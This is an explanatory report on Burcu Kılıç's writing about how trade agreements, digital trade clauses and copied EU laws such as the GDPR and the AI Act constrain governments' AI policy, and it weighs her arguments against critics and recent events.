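# Burcu Kılıç on AI governance, trade rules and digital sovereignty

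## Who is Burcu Kılıç and what has she written for CIGI?

Burcu Kılıç is a lawyer who writes about trade agreements, intellectual property and technology policy. She is a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Canada. English-language publishers usually print her name as "Kilic". Her recent work is about the constraints many governments face in governing artificial intelligence. A few American companies own most of the computing infrastructure, the laws that other countries copy come largely from Europe, and trade agreements restrict what governments may demand of foreign technology firms. She thinks this leaves most countries, especially developing ones, too little room to decide what AI they want and who should build it.

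She took her first law degree at Ankara University. Her Harvard Kennedy School biography also lists a master's degree in information technology law from Stockholm University, and a master's in intellectual property law and a doctorate from Queen Mary University of London. Her doctorate was about medicines and became a book, *Boosting Pharmaceutical Innovation in the Post-TRIPS Era*. By 2014 she was working at Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation in Washington, DC, according to a notice on the law blog The IPKat, *Boosting Pharma Innovation after TRIPS* (2014). She led its research on access to medicines and later directed its Digital Rights Program. She later became head of policy at Frontier Technology, an initiative of the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy.

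Her profiles list her CIGI fellowship as current. In 2025 the magazine Third World Resurgence also described her as a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard's Carr Center. Her faculty page at George Washington University's Elliott School of International Affairs lists both fellowships and a part-time post there as professorial lecturer. Metaverse Safety Week's page lists her as a senior adviser to XRSI, a virtual reality safety group. The last two pages are undated, and fellowships like the one at Harvard usually run for a fixed term, so her Harvard fellowship may have ended by late 2026.

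### Her writing on trade and AI

CIGI published three of the five texts that matter most for this report. The other two came from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, the foundation close to the German Greens, and the AI Now Institute, a New York research institute critical of large technology companies.

- May 2021, Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung: Kılıç (2021), in *Shaping the Future of Multilateralism*, argues that technology companies use trade talks to escape the regulation now catching up with them in rich countries, and that poorer countries join those talks before they have a digital policy of their own.
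- 16 November 2023, CIGI: in *Washington Takes a Step Toward Greater Openness in Digital Trade* (2023) she welcomes the United States' withdrawal of its support for several digital trade rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO).
- 29 February 2024, CIGI: "As Global Trade Goes Digital, Trust Becomes Critical" is the second of the three CIGI texts.
- October 2024, AI Now Institute: *Beyond Growth and Competitiveness* (2024), her chapter in a report on European AI policy, opens with the worldwide return of industrial policy, meaning state action to steer an economy towards chosen industries.
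- March 2025, CIGI: CIGI's *AI, Innovation and the Public Good* (2025), number 318 in its series of papers, is her longest treatment of AI and sets out how a country might build up its own capacity and depend less on a few companies.

Kılıç has long been a campaigner as well as a scholar, and her texts are best read as arguments for one side, backed by a good deal of reading. At the time of the Böll study, she was US co-chair of the digital policy committee of the Trans-Atlantic Consumer Dialogue, a forum of American and European consumer groups. She also sat on the council of the Progressive International, an alliance of left-wing parties and movements. CIGI notes in the 2025 paper that the opinions are her own. In that paper, she describes her recommendations as "a call to action" and writes that there is a consensus that neoliberalism (her word for the free-market policy of the decades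 after 1980) failed "spectacularly". Many trade economists would deny that this consensus exists.

Her emphasis shifted over these four years. In 2021 and 2023 she mostly asked which laws the trade rules stop a government from passing. The Böll study barely mentions AI, listing it among technologies from which most of the least developed countries remain excluded. By March 2025 she was writing entirely about AI, and mostly about what a government should do with the freedom it has. That problem is harder, because a government can quickly refuse to sign a clause but needs decades and a lot of money to develop research groups and companies that can do without Microsoft's servers.

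### From medicines to AI

Kılıç began with the same problem. TRIPS, the WTO's treaty on intellectual property, has been in force since 1995. It requires members to grant patents of at least twenty years in every field of technology, including medicines, though poorer countries were given longer to comply. Before TRIPS, a country could choose not to grant drug patents while its own industry developed. India granted none on drug products from the early 1970s until 2005, and in those years its companies became large suppliers of cheap generic medicines. The treaty prevented most countries that were developing later from doing the same. In her thesis, *Boosting pharmaceutical innovation in the post-trips era*, Kılıç describes the resulting dilemma for developing countries, which must meet international patent standards while protecting local industry so that people can afford their medicines.

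She approached it by studying countries that had built a drug industry. The book compares the United States, Japan, South Korea and Israel, then follows the Israeli company Teva, which grew into one of the world's largest makers of generic drugs. According to its publisher, Edward Elgar Publishing, one of the book's central questions is how far such lessons apply to a developing country today. The question is difficult because Japan allowed no patents on drug substances until 1976, and South Korea none until 1987, so both did much of their catching up under looser rules than those that now bind countries trying to do the same.

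Kılıç moved from working on drugs to working on software through the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement that twelve Pacific countries finished negotiating in 2015. Its chapter on intellectual property alarmed health campaigners, but few people outside the industry had thought about its chapter on electronic commerce. Negotiators' drafts of other chapters leaked for years, but the e-commerce draft never did. In November 2015 Kılıç and Tamir Israel published an analysis of the e-commerce chapter for Public Citizen and a Canadian law clinic. The United States then pulled out of the agreement. Kılıç writes in the Böll study that the eleven remaining countries suspended or changed 22 provisions, including some of the disputed rules on drug patents, but kept all the e-commerce rules.

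In the 2025 paper she draws on her 2014 book for three things. The first is the example of South Korea, where the state initially directed the effort to catch up and later turned to research and local innovation, until Korean firms led the world in semiconductors and display screens. The second is the role of universities in the early industrial growth of the United States, Germany and Japan. The third is the paper's central idea, the national innovation system, meaning the firms, universities, public bodies and rules whose interaction produces new technology in a country and spreads it. Bengt-Åke Lundvall, a Danish economist, introduced the term "innovation system" in 1985. He argued that inventions come from the relations between organisations, such as a laboratory and the factory that uses its results, more than from any one organisation alone. If that is right, a country cannot import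 an industry by buying its machines, and two countries that buy the same technology will get different results because their institutions and skills differ.

The CIGI paper also uses Japan's car industry to illustrate older industrial policy tools. The government subsidised domestic carmakers, lent to them and gave them tax breaks. It kept tariffs high and foreign investment under strict control, and it asked General Motors and Ford to leave. For this history Kılıç relies on the economist Ha-Joon Chang's *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), which argues that rich countries developed with the help of protection and subsidy, then wrote rules that deny both to others. She applies Chang's question to AI, asking how a country that starts late can build its own capacity under rules written by those ahead of it.

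The comparison with medicines works well for the politics but less well for the remedy. A drug patent is a legal right that a state grants and can sometimes override. TRIPS lets a government license a local firm to make a patented medicine without the owner's consent, and competent chemists can then usually copy the molecule. In AI, the main obstacle is physical and commercial. Kılıç stresses that nearly every start-up and research laboratory depends on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for compute, the processing power of specialised data-centre chips used to train and run AI models. A government cannot obtain compute by suspending a legal provision. Better trade rules would help by letting a country attach conditions to the companies that own the chips, or favour local ones, but they would not provide the chips themselves.

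Kılıç thinks newcomers have a chance. The 2025 paper opens with DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose R1 model performed close to OpenAI's best in January 2025 although it cost less and ran on less advanced chips. This is weak evidence for newcomers in general, since DeepSeek could draw on Chinese engineers and capital and a very large home market. Kılıç partly concedes this later in the paper, where she writes that many countries have tried to copy parts of China's strategy and often fallen short, because they lacked money, institutional connections or political will, or because they aimed at very large models.

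### The terms she uses

Kılıç gives several definitions of industrial policy. The simplest is any state intervention that promotes particular industries or activities. A stricter one, which she takes from the economists Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik, requires that the government be trying to change the structure of the economy, and so be choosing deliberately what to favour. A tax break for a foreign company's data centre is industrial policy in the simple sense, but may not be in the strict sense if the centre employs few people and local firms learn nothing from it. Kılıç is using the strict sense when she complains that most national AI strategies "end up being AI adoption strategies".

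Digital sovereignty is a looser term, which she uses in the 2025 paper without defining. It is most useful when it means a country's practical ability to set rules for the digital systems it depends on and to keep control over them. In this sense it is a matter of degree, and she writes of "some degree" of it as a realistic aim even for small economies. It differs from data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country. A company can comply with such a law by building a data centre in the country and still run it, or switch it off, from abroad.

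European law is part of her argument because so many other governments copy it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, phases in duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and sets separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models. It applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The spread of EU rules beyond the EU, either because firms apply them worldwide or because other states copy them, is known as the Brussels effect.

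Policy space is the freedom a government keeps, under its international commitments, to choose its own laws and economic measures. Suppose a labour ministry wants to inspect the software a foreign company uses to sort job applicants. If the country has signed a trade agreement with a source-code clause, it may have lost the policy space to make that inspection a condition of doing business there. Every treaty takes away some policy space, usually on purpose, because the other side gives up the same amount and exporters on both sides can then plan ahead. To object to an agreement for reducing policy space, Kılıç therefore has to show that the loss outweighs the gain or that the wrong people bear it, and much of her writing on trade is an attempt to do so.

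The source-code clause is one of several digital trade rules found in trade agreements. These rules protect cross-border data flows, bar governments from requiring local data storage, shield source code and often algorithms, and require equal treatment for foreign digital products. Older agreements put such matters under "electronic commerce", and lawyers have not settled the field's boundaries; *What Are Digital Trade and Digital Trade Law* notes that a uniform definition is hard to find. The same essay lists data localisation as a modern trade barrier. Kılıç is suspicious of that vocabulary. A privacy law that keeps personal data in the country is a trade barrier to a company that wants to move the data abroad, and in the Böll study she calls "digital protectionism", the industry's name for such laws, "easy to assert, hard to define".

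## How does she think trade agreements limit what governments can do about AI?

Kılıç starts from an older conflict between trade law and industrial policy. Trade agreements now restrict the kinds of tariffs, subsidies and investment controls that helped build Japan's car industry. The WTO's agreement on investment measures, for example, bars governments from requiring foreign factories to buy local parts. In her AI Now chapter, Kılıç writes that what companies label trade barriers "are the very measures industrial policy depends on". In the later CIGI paper, from March 2025, she calls industrial policy and the neoliberal trade agenda "fundamentally incompatible".

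That goes too far. WTO rules prohibit subsidies that depend on exports or on the use of local goods, but a government can still pay for research, training and much else. Digital trade rules leave room for spending too. For example, the digital chapter of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020 and reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), exempts subsidies, state loans and guarantees from its rule on equal treatment of digital products. It also does not cover public procurement. Mexico could therefore pay a Mexican company to build a language model, but it could not require an American cloud company to put servers in Mexico before doing business there. The rules mostly restrict what a government may demand of foreign companies, so they matter most to governments with little money to spend instead. Kılıç does not put it this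 way, but this difference makes her case stronger for developing countries than for Europe.

### Data flows and server location

In the Böll study, Kılıç traces the disputed rules to the e-commerce chapter of the TPP. Its data-flow clause requires governments to let companies send data abroad, including personal data. Governments may restrict transfers for a legitimate public purpose such as privacy, but only as far as that purpose requires. Kılıç thinks rules like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits transfers to countries with weaker protection, are very unlikely to pass this test. That looks too pessimistic, because the United Kingdom joined the TPP's successor in December 2024 and kept its own version of the GDPR, though another member could still challenge that version.

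The TPP barred governments from requiring companies to use local servers, but allowed exceptions for public policy. Kılıç points out that later American agreements dropped these exceptions, and the USMCA article is indeed a single sentence with no exceptions. General exceptions elsewhere in USMCA, such as the one for public morals, apply to the digital chapter, but they would be of little use to a government that wanted local data centres for economic reasons.

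Defenders of these clauses say they help small companies most. ITIF (2022), a Washington think tank that generally favours open digital trade, argues that digital agreements help start-ups and small firms to trade, since the internet makes distance matter less. This argument is persuasive for server location. If ten countries each demanded local storage, Amazon could build ten data centres, but a Kenyan software company with customers in all ten countries could not. Kılıç argues in the CIGI paper that free-flow clauses often shield large foreign companies from local privacy law, while domestic firms bear the cost of complying. She gives no figures. Who gains probably depends on how many of a country's companies sell digital services abroad, and the poorest countries have few.

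Governments take the clauses seriously because they can lose a case over them. At the WTO, a member that wins a dispute may impose trade sanctions until the other side changes its law, and Kılıç writes that the losing country almost always changes it. The TPP also let foreign investors bring claims against governments before arbitration panels. She worries about laws that governments have to repeal, and also about laws they never pass because they expect a challenge. This deterrent effect is plausible but hard to measure, since there is little evidence of laws that ministries quietly dropped.

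She thinks timing makes the problem worse, because a country that joins trade talks without a digital policy can give up the right to demand something before it knows whether it will need it. Developing countries in this position often had trade officials who knew little about the technology, and rich countries pressed them to take part. AI is the obvious example, since the TPP's clauses predate ChatGPT by seven years. Negotiators copied those clauses into later agreements, sometimes with footnotes originally written for the United States.

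Research by Wendy Li in the *Socio-Economic Review* supports part of this history. According to the Oman Observer's *How the Biden Administration Took the Pen Away From Meta*, a reposted column, Li explains how American trade officials came to promote an agenda nearly identical to what Google, Apple and Meta wanted. This shows who shaped the rules but not whether they are bad for other countries, because a clause that suits Google may also suit a small exporter. Third World Network, a campaign group that reposted Kılıç's 2023 article with its own introduction, gives a better example of a poor bargain. In late 2023 South-East Asian governments were deciding whether to ratify an expanded trade agreement with Australia and New Zealand that contained data-flow rules. The group wrote that they would gain no new market access in return, because Australia and New Zealand already had to charge zero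 tariffs on all South-East Asian exports.

Kılıç applies the same reasoning to Europe when she criticises the Draghi report of September 2024. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote it for the European Commission on how the EU could become more competitive. She likes much of it, including its call for an active industrial policy and its concern for workers whom globalisation left behind. She objects to its advice to keep barriers low for digital goods, services and infrastructure from the United States so that Europe has access to the latest AI models and processors. She finds it unclear how this would make Europe less dependent on Big Tech.

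Draghi is more convincing than Kılıç on processors, because European start-ups need American-designed chips and a tariff on them would hurt the companies she wants to help. Her objection is stronger on cloud services. If low barriers also mean lenient privacy or competition rules, Europe gives up some of its few means of influencing the companies it depends on. "Low barriers" can mean low tariffs or lenient regulation, and the EU could reasonably choose cheap chips and strict rules.

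### Can a regulator inspect a foreign AI system?

Sections of trade agreements are often less restrictive than their opening lines suggest, as the source-code clause shows. Kılıç argues in the Böll study that secrecy around source code can hide bias and discrimination from the public and make decisions harder to contest. If the labour ministry that wants to inspect software for sorting job applicants is Canadian and the software is American, Article 19.16 of USMCA says Canada may not require access to the source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software.

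The article's second paragraph lets a regulator or court require the company to make the code available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The TPP's clause covered only mass-market software and did not mention algorithms, but it had no such general exception for regulators. Kılıç acknowledged in 2023 that USMCA brought both new obligations and "a few exceptions".

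The EU's AI Act is a useful comparison with USMCA, although Kılıç does not make it herself and the EU is not a party to USMCA. The provision in the European Commission's *Article 74* gives the national authorities that police products on the market full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to develop it. They can get the source code only if they give reasons, need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have either exhausted tests and audits based on the company's own data and documents or found them insufficient. They must keep whatever they obtain confidential.

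If Canada copied Article 74 of the AI Act, a request for the code of one hiring system would almost certainly fall within the USMCA exception, because it would be a specific inspection by a regulator with a duty of confidentiality. Access to the training data should raise no problem under Article 19.16 either, since data are not source code. CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, says that AI regulation either does not intersect with trade agreements or is "perfectly compatible" with them, which is roughly right for a law like the AI Act.

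The exception does not cover some other laws that a government might reasonably want. Canada could not make every supplier of high-risk AI deposit its source code before sale, because this would be a condition of sale and not part of a specific investigation. It is less clear whether Canada could require yearly audits of all hiring software. "Inspection" and "examination" are broad words, but "specific" suggests that the regulator needs a particular case. The exception also covers only regulators and courts, so a trade union or university researcher could not rely on it, and a private auditor working for the ministry might not be able to either.

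Lawyers disagree about how much these gaps matter, and they have little practical experience to draw on. *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025), from Kılıç's former employer Public Citizen, calls the exception "limited". In testimony to Canada's parliament recorded on openparliament.ca, a speaker said that the clause made access to code "difficult or potentially impossible", but that nobody had tested it yet. The speaker's claim about access ignores the exception. Still, a cautious ministry might drop an audit plan that a panel would have allowed, which is the kind of loss Kılıç has in mind.

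Access to source code may matter less for AI than for older software. A trained model's behavior depends heavily on its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, and Article 19.16 does not mention them. A regulator can also learn a lot about a hiring system without its source code, by sending it thousands of invented applications and comparing the results. The three governments could still extend the clause to cover weights. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker*, kept by an association of trade-compliance professionals, lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible results of the agreement's current review. The association had found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal for the digital chapter in published government texts.

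### The American reversal of 2023

The United States had written most of these rules, but in late October 2023 it stopped promoting several of them at the WTO. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) withdrew its proposals on data flows, server location and source code from talks on electronic commerce. It also withdrew a proposal on equal treatment of digital products, according to CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*. Katherine Tai, who then led the office, argued that the country should settle its own laws first and said that getting ahead of those decisions would probably be "policy suicide".

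Kılıç welcomed the withdrawal within weeks. She wrote that the old proposals came from a time when people saw social media mostly as fun and generative AI was not yet on the horizon. She also linked the withdrawal to President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days later, because she thought both prepared the ground for regulation. She wanted trade officials to take "a deep breath" and consult competition, consumer and labour agencies, small businesses and workers' groups. In the CIGI paper, she urges other countries to follow the United States in stepping back from the existing framework for digital trade.

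Many people in Washington thought the withdrawal was a blunder. ICAS's *TnT Dispatch* (2023) reports that Senator Ron Wyden, the Democrat who chaired the committee responsible for trade, accused USTR of "abandoning our democratic allies" with "virtually zero consultation with Congress", even though USTR had said it was acting to give Congress more room. The administration also seemed divided. CSIS notes that three days after the withdrawal, the United States agreed to a G7 trade ministers' statement that strongly supported free data flows.

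ITIF's *USTR Tai's Justification to Take a Time-out on Digital Trade* (2023) rejects the claim that the United States needed policy space for new privacy laws before it could negotiate. Susan Aaronson, also a senior fellow at CIGI, agrees in *The US-led digital trade world order is under attack* that the reversal was a mistake. She does not oppose regulating Big Tech, but thinks the United States can do it "without disrupting the cross-border data flows" on which its economy depends. Her objection is more serious than the lobbyists' because she shares much of Kılıç's aim and disagrees about whether the trade rules hinder it.

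Events in the United States did not help Kılıç's argument, as Congress passed neither a general privacy law nor a general AI law before Biden left office in January 2025. The withdrawal also left USMCA unchanged, so American regulators still had to respect its source-code clause when dealing with Canadian and Mexican companies. Other countries gained more, because the United States, the strongest supporter of the disputed clauses, had stopped asking for them.

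### What the WTO agreement contains

The talks continued without American leadership. They had begun in 2019 among some WTO members, coordinated by Australia, Japan and Singapore. In her AI Now chapter of October 2024, Kılıç accuses those three countries and the EU of becoming "the guardians of surveillance-capitalist digital trade rules". Surveillance capitalism is the business of collecting data about people's behaviour and profiting from it. She suggests that the three coordinators acted "perhaps in exchange for billions of tech investments". She cites reports of Microsoft's plans for data centres in Japan and Australia, but these reports do not show that anyone made such a bargain.

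Her main evidence for the charge is the text that the negotiators published on 26 July 2024, but the disputed clauses are not in it. CCIA (2024) complained that the agreement "excluded core provisions relating to data flows, data localization, and source code protection". Kılıç cites the Japanese trade ministry's announcement, *Stabilised Text Achieved in WTO Joint Statement Initiative on Electronic Commerce* (METI, 2024), which describes 38 articles on matters such as digital trade documents, electronic payments, cybersecurity and consumer protection. Sweden's National Board of Trade found that the regulatory provisions generally lacked strong binding commitments, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024).

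Her charge is therefore wrong about the agreement, but more accurate about what some of these governments wanted. Third World Network noted that when the United States withdrew, Japan and Singapore were still proposing rules of the disputed kind, and the EU was proposing one on source code. These governments may try again, since the agreement provides for a review within two years of its entry into force. WITA's *WTO Members Seal Plurilateral E-Commerce Deal* explains that members could then return to data transfers, localisation and source code. The charge fits the EU least well. Kılıç herself grants that the EU protected privacy in its trade agreements, and Propp (2024), in *Transatlantic Digital Trade Protections*, sees Washington's reversal as a move towards the EU's belief that governments should have more room to regulate Big Tech.

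The agreement does take away one tool that matters to poorer countries. It permanently bans customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software or films. WTO members had observed a temporary ban for more than 25 years, but it lapsed in March 2026. According to Global Trade Review's *Breakaway group of WTO members adopts first global digital trade rules*, the United States wanted to make it permanent, while countries such as Brazil and India, which hoped to benefit from tariffs, wanted a shorter extension. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the ban was still not in force in October 2026. Countries can therefore try such duties unless another treaty stops them, but those that join the new agreement will lose that option once it takes effect.

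The E-Commerce Agreement has not yet taken effect. Other members blocked its entry into the WTO's rules, so 66 members, including China, the EU, Benin, Burkina Faso and Laos, adopted interim arrangements in March 2026 to apply it among themselves. The United States stayed out. The group hopes to bring the agreement into force by mid-2027, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*. By July it had 67 participants, but the United States and Brazil had joined India and Pakistan in questioning its legal status, as Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports. Pakistan said it had no problem with the content, but objected to a group using the WTO's staff and director-general for an agreement that the full membership had not accepted.

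### Tariff deals and China's new clause

The United States has meanwhile used the threat of tariffs to get digital commitments more directly. On 26 October 2025 President Trump signed trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia, which had been facing high American tariffs. Both promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. Malaysia also agreed to consult Washington before entering any new digital trade agreement that would jeopardise essential American interests. USMCA's digital chapter contains no comparable promise about dealings with other countries. Malaysia's promise fits Kılıç's picture of an unequal bargain better than the WTO agreement does. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the tariffs did not authorise them. This removed the threat the two countries had negotiated under, although the administration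 soon turned to other tariff laws.

China's behaviour has surprised both sides of the 2023 debate. *Breaking Down the U.S. Reversal on Digital Trade* recounts that American lawmakers had warned that China would fill the void if the United States stepped back. China stayed in the WTO group that the United States left. But on 30 October 2026 its commerce ministry announced that an updated trade agreement with Switzerland would protect source code, the first such clause in any of China's bilateral trade agreements, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (Eastmoney, 2026). China now has software companies with their own secrets to protect abroad. A developing country that wants to keep its right to demand source code may soon have to refuse such clauses from China as well as the United States.

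## Whose interests does she think international AI policy serves?

Kılıç ends her AI Now chapter by asking who sets the rules for the world's digital economy and who benefits from them. She calls for European workers and citizens to have a voice like the one she thought American workers had gained under President Biden. In her CIGI paper five months later, she discusses the many countries that mostly adopt policies written elsewhere. She thinks those policies tend to benefit a few large technology companies, sometimes contrary to what their drafters intended.

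Kılıç thinks American trade officials deliberately helped the large technology companies. In an essay for the Harvard Kennedy School, she calls the US Trade Representative the "angel protector" of Big Tech's interests abroad. Kılıç (2025), in *From NAFTA to Surveillance Capitalism*, traces this support to the American e-commerce policy of 1997, which favoured minimal regulation and left the industry to govern itself. European officials wrote strict laws and did not aim to help the companies, but other governments copied those laws without the means to enforce them, and Kılıç believes the large companies benefited there too.

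She sees a similar bias in the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. In October 2024 its technology ministers stressed "the importance of cloud computing" for digital public services. In most countries that means renting from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so advice to put schools and hospitals on the cloud often amounts to advice to buy from them. Renting can still be sensible, as it was for Ukraine, which moved government data to foreign clouds in 2022, out of reach of Russian missiles. Kılıç's objection is stronger for a small country that puts its health records on one company's servers and has no plan for leaving.

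She also distrusts the AI companies' own warnings. In the CIGI paper she accuses them of "a double-sided game" in which they warn about AI's long-term risks while releasing new products and promising higher productivity. She thinks this has helped create momentum for adoption, and she describes infrastructure and skills as "more fundamental issues" for governments than the risks in the headlines. The companies do behave this way, which is a good reason not to let them write the safety rules, but it isn't evidence that their warnings are false. Many researchers with nothing to sell have given the same warnings, and a company that believed them might still build the technology because it feared a less careful rival would build it first.

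### Did copying the GDPR help large companies?

Kılıç's main example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. She argues that many countries copied it without adapting it to their own conditions. They often lacked the regulators, legal tools and outside groups needed to enforce it, so large foreign companies faced little or no enforcement, and data-flow clauses protected them further. Domestic companies had to comply, and the extra cost made it harder for them to compete. In the paper she names no country where this happened and cites no study of it.

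She is right that the law spread widely, but governments had a practical reason to stay close to the original. The EU lets personal data move freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate, and Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, notes that this made other countries keen to meet its standards. A country that departs too far from the EU's law may lose this free flow of data. If its companies handle customer records for European firms, a law that fits local conditions badly may still be worth having.

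Indonesia fits her account well. It passed a data protection law in 2022, and its president was supposed to appoint an authority by 2024 to enforce it. *How the United States Used Tariff Deals to Weaken Tech Regulation* (Rudnitzki, Pradipta and colleagues, 2026) reports that this had not happened by April 2026. In July 2025, Indonesia had promised certainty that companies could transfer personal data to the United States, in return for lower US tariffs. Wahyudi Djafar, a former director of an Indonesian policy institute, told the reporters that companies knew full enforcement would prevent such transfers.

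Other countries have acted against the largest companies. In July 2024 Nigeria's competition and consumer agency fined Meta $220 million over its handling of Nigerians' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine the following April. Also in July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI. It lifted the order about two months later, after Meta agreed to inform users better and make it easier for them to object. Brazil's law closely follows the GDPR, so a copied law did work against a large foreign company, in a case about AI. Kılıç's "no/limited enforcement" is therefore too sweeping for the larger developing countries. Nigeria and Brazil each have more than 200 million people, and Meta would be reluctant to leave either market, which gives them much more leverage than a small country has.

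Kılıç had written about another way to act against such companies in *Turkey Versus Facebook*. The Turkish Competition Authority investigated Meta on its own initiative, and a law professor in Ankara also complained. Gen Temizer's *Turkey's Competition Board Fines Meta* reports that in October 2022 the authority's board ruled that Meta had abused its dominant position by collecting personal data. The fine was about 347 million lira, then roughly $19 million, which was small for Meta. Turkey used competition law, and Nigeria's fine also came from an agency with competition powers. These cases count against Kılıç's claim that large companies escape, but they support her advice in the CIGI paper that countries use the antitrust powers they already have.

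Enforcement has also been difficult in Europe, where the GDPR originated. Most of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator handles many of the important cases. European Policy Centre's *The EU has let US tech giants run riot* calls its record "dismal". But ITIF figures republished by WITA (2025) show that American companies have received more than 80 percent of the fines collected under the GDPR, and Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. Both descriptions may be fair, because a regulator can impose large fines after years of proceedings and still leave a company's business model mostly intact. If rich European states struggle to enforce the law, a poor fit with local conditions can explain only part of the weak enforcement elsewhere.

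ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) supports her claim about domestic companies. It calls the spread of EU rules "regulatory imperialism" and says GDPR-like laws have brought high costs to innovation in developing countries. But ITIF, whose donors include large technology companies, wants developing countries to have alternatives to EU-style rules for AI, whereas Kılıç wants rules that local regulators can enforce against those same companies. The cost argument is also incomplete, because a small local company can ignore an unenforced law as easily as Google can. Local companies suffer more only if the regulator pursues them because they are easier to reach, or if their customers insist on compliance. Kılıç does not show how often either happens.

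### Is AI law spreading in the same way?

Kılıç writes in the CIGI paper that "the same trend is emerging with AI-related regulations and strategies". She does not analyse the EU's AI Act by name in that paper or in the AI Now chapter, but the Act is the obvious law to test her prediction on.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who developed the idea of the Brussels effect, expects companies to apply EU standards worldwide when separate versions of a product would cost too much. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act*, however, attributes the adoption of GDPR provisions abroad to legislatures, not companies. Kılıç is also mainly concerned with legislatures. She says the Brussels effect has often "turned out to be hype", by which she means that the laws spread but didn't change much.

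Crum doubts that the AI Act will spread like the GDPR. He prefers the theory of experimentalist governance, in which no single authority sets the rules. Governments facing the same uncertain problem try different measures, watch each other's results and copy selectively. He thinks the theory fits AI because AI's risks are less well understood than those of earlier digital technology, and because companies can easily adapt an AI product to each market. Meta did something like this in July 2024, when it said it would withhold from the EU its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text.

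Crum also thinks the Act itself is hard to copy. It consists largely of procedures and leaves many standards for later. It gives national authorities most of the work on high-risk systems but puts general-purpose models under an office in Brussels, and either approach may prevail. Crum based this August 2025 assessment on the text of the Act and the nature of the market, and he says it was too early to measure the Act's effects abroad.

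Crum's reasoning partly conflicts with Kılıç's. He expects the market for AI applications to stay fragmented because users can swap one model for another, while she thinks a few companies control the whole field through cloud services and compute. Both could be right, since a hospital may be able to choose among twenty diagnostic tools that all run on Amazon's servers. But if only a few companies make the underlying models, those companies could spread EU rules for the models even to countries that don't copy the AI Act.

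So far few legislatures have copied the EU's AI Act closely. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports that the Act has had little global impact and cites Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin, who finds it too complex and confusing for regulators looking for a ready-made text. Privacy Laws & Business gives Chile as an example of a country that is following it closely. South Korea has been more selective. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places duties on "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and hiring, much as the EU does for high-risk ones. But it bans no practices, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The EU's maximum for breaking its bans is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Korean legislators adapted what they borrowed, which is what Kılıç recommends and Crum predicts.

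Countries that do copy the AI Act are copying a law that the EU is still changing. Its bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Duties for makers of general-purpose models also began in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025, Kinstellar's *GDPR x AI* recorded the Commission's promise of "no stop the clock, no grace period, and no pause". That same month, however, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into products such as medical devices.

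The Commission then missed its legal deadline of February 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and the technical standards were also unfinished, King & Spalding's *Reading Between the Lines* notes. In May 2026 the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to revise the Act, according to FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, but AI Is Everywhere*. The hiring rules are therefore unlikely to apply before December 2027. A government that copied the original text in 2024 now has to decide whether to copy the delay too. The same package of proposals would amend the GDPR. Civil society groups quoted in Jahangir's *What Is Europe Trying to Achieve With Its Omnibus and Sovereignty Push* call the package the "biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history".

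Pressure from Washington has become a bigger obstacle to EU-style laws than their complexity. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that sorts systems by risk, as the EU does, and adds payment for authors whose work trains AI. The lower house was due to vote in 2025. In February 2025 the lobby group CCIA listed the bill among its priority trade barriers, and the United States later imposed high tariffs on Brazil. By April 2026 the bill had stalled. Alexandre Gonzales, a Brazilian digital rights campaigner, told Rudnitzki and colleagues that the pressure fell mainly on this bill. CCIA replied that tariff talks can't always be directly linked to the timing of regulation. This is a fair but limited point, since AI bills stall in many parliaments without tariff pressure.

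Brazil is not alone. In March 2025, Turkey was planning EU-style rules for dominant technology companies, which risked American retaliation (Fortune, 2025). Giardini (2025), in *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?*, calls the signed tariff deals "only the visible tip of the iceberg" because governments are also changing domestic digital policies. CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine* contrasts this use of tariffs with the Biden administration's more measured approach to allies' digital rules.

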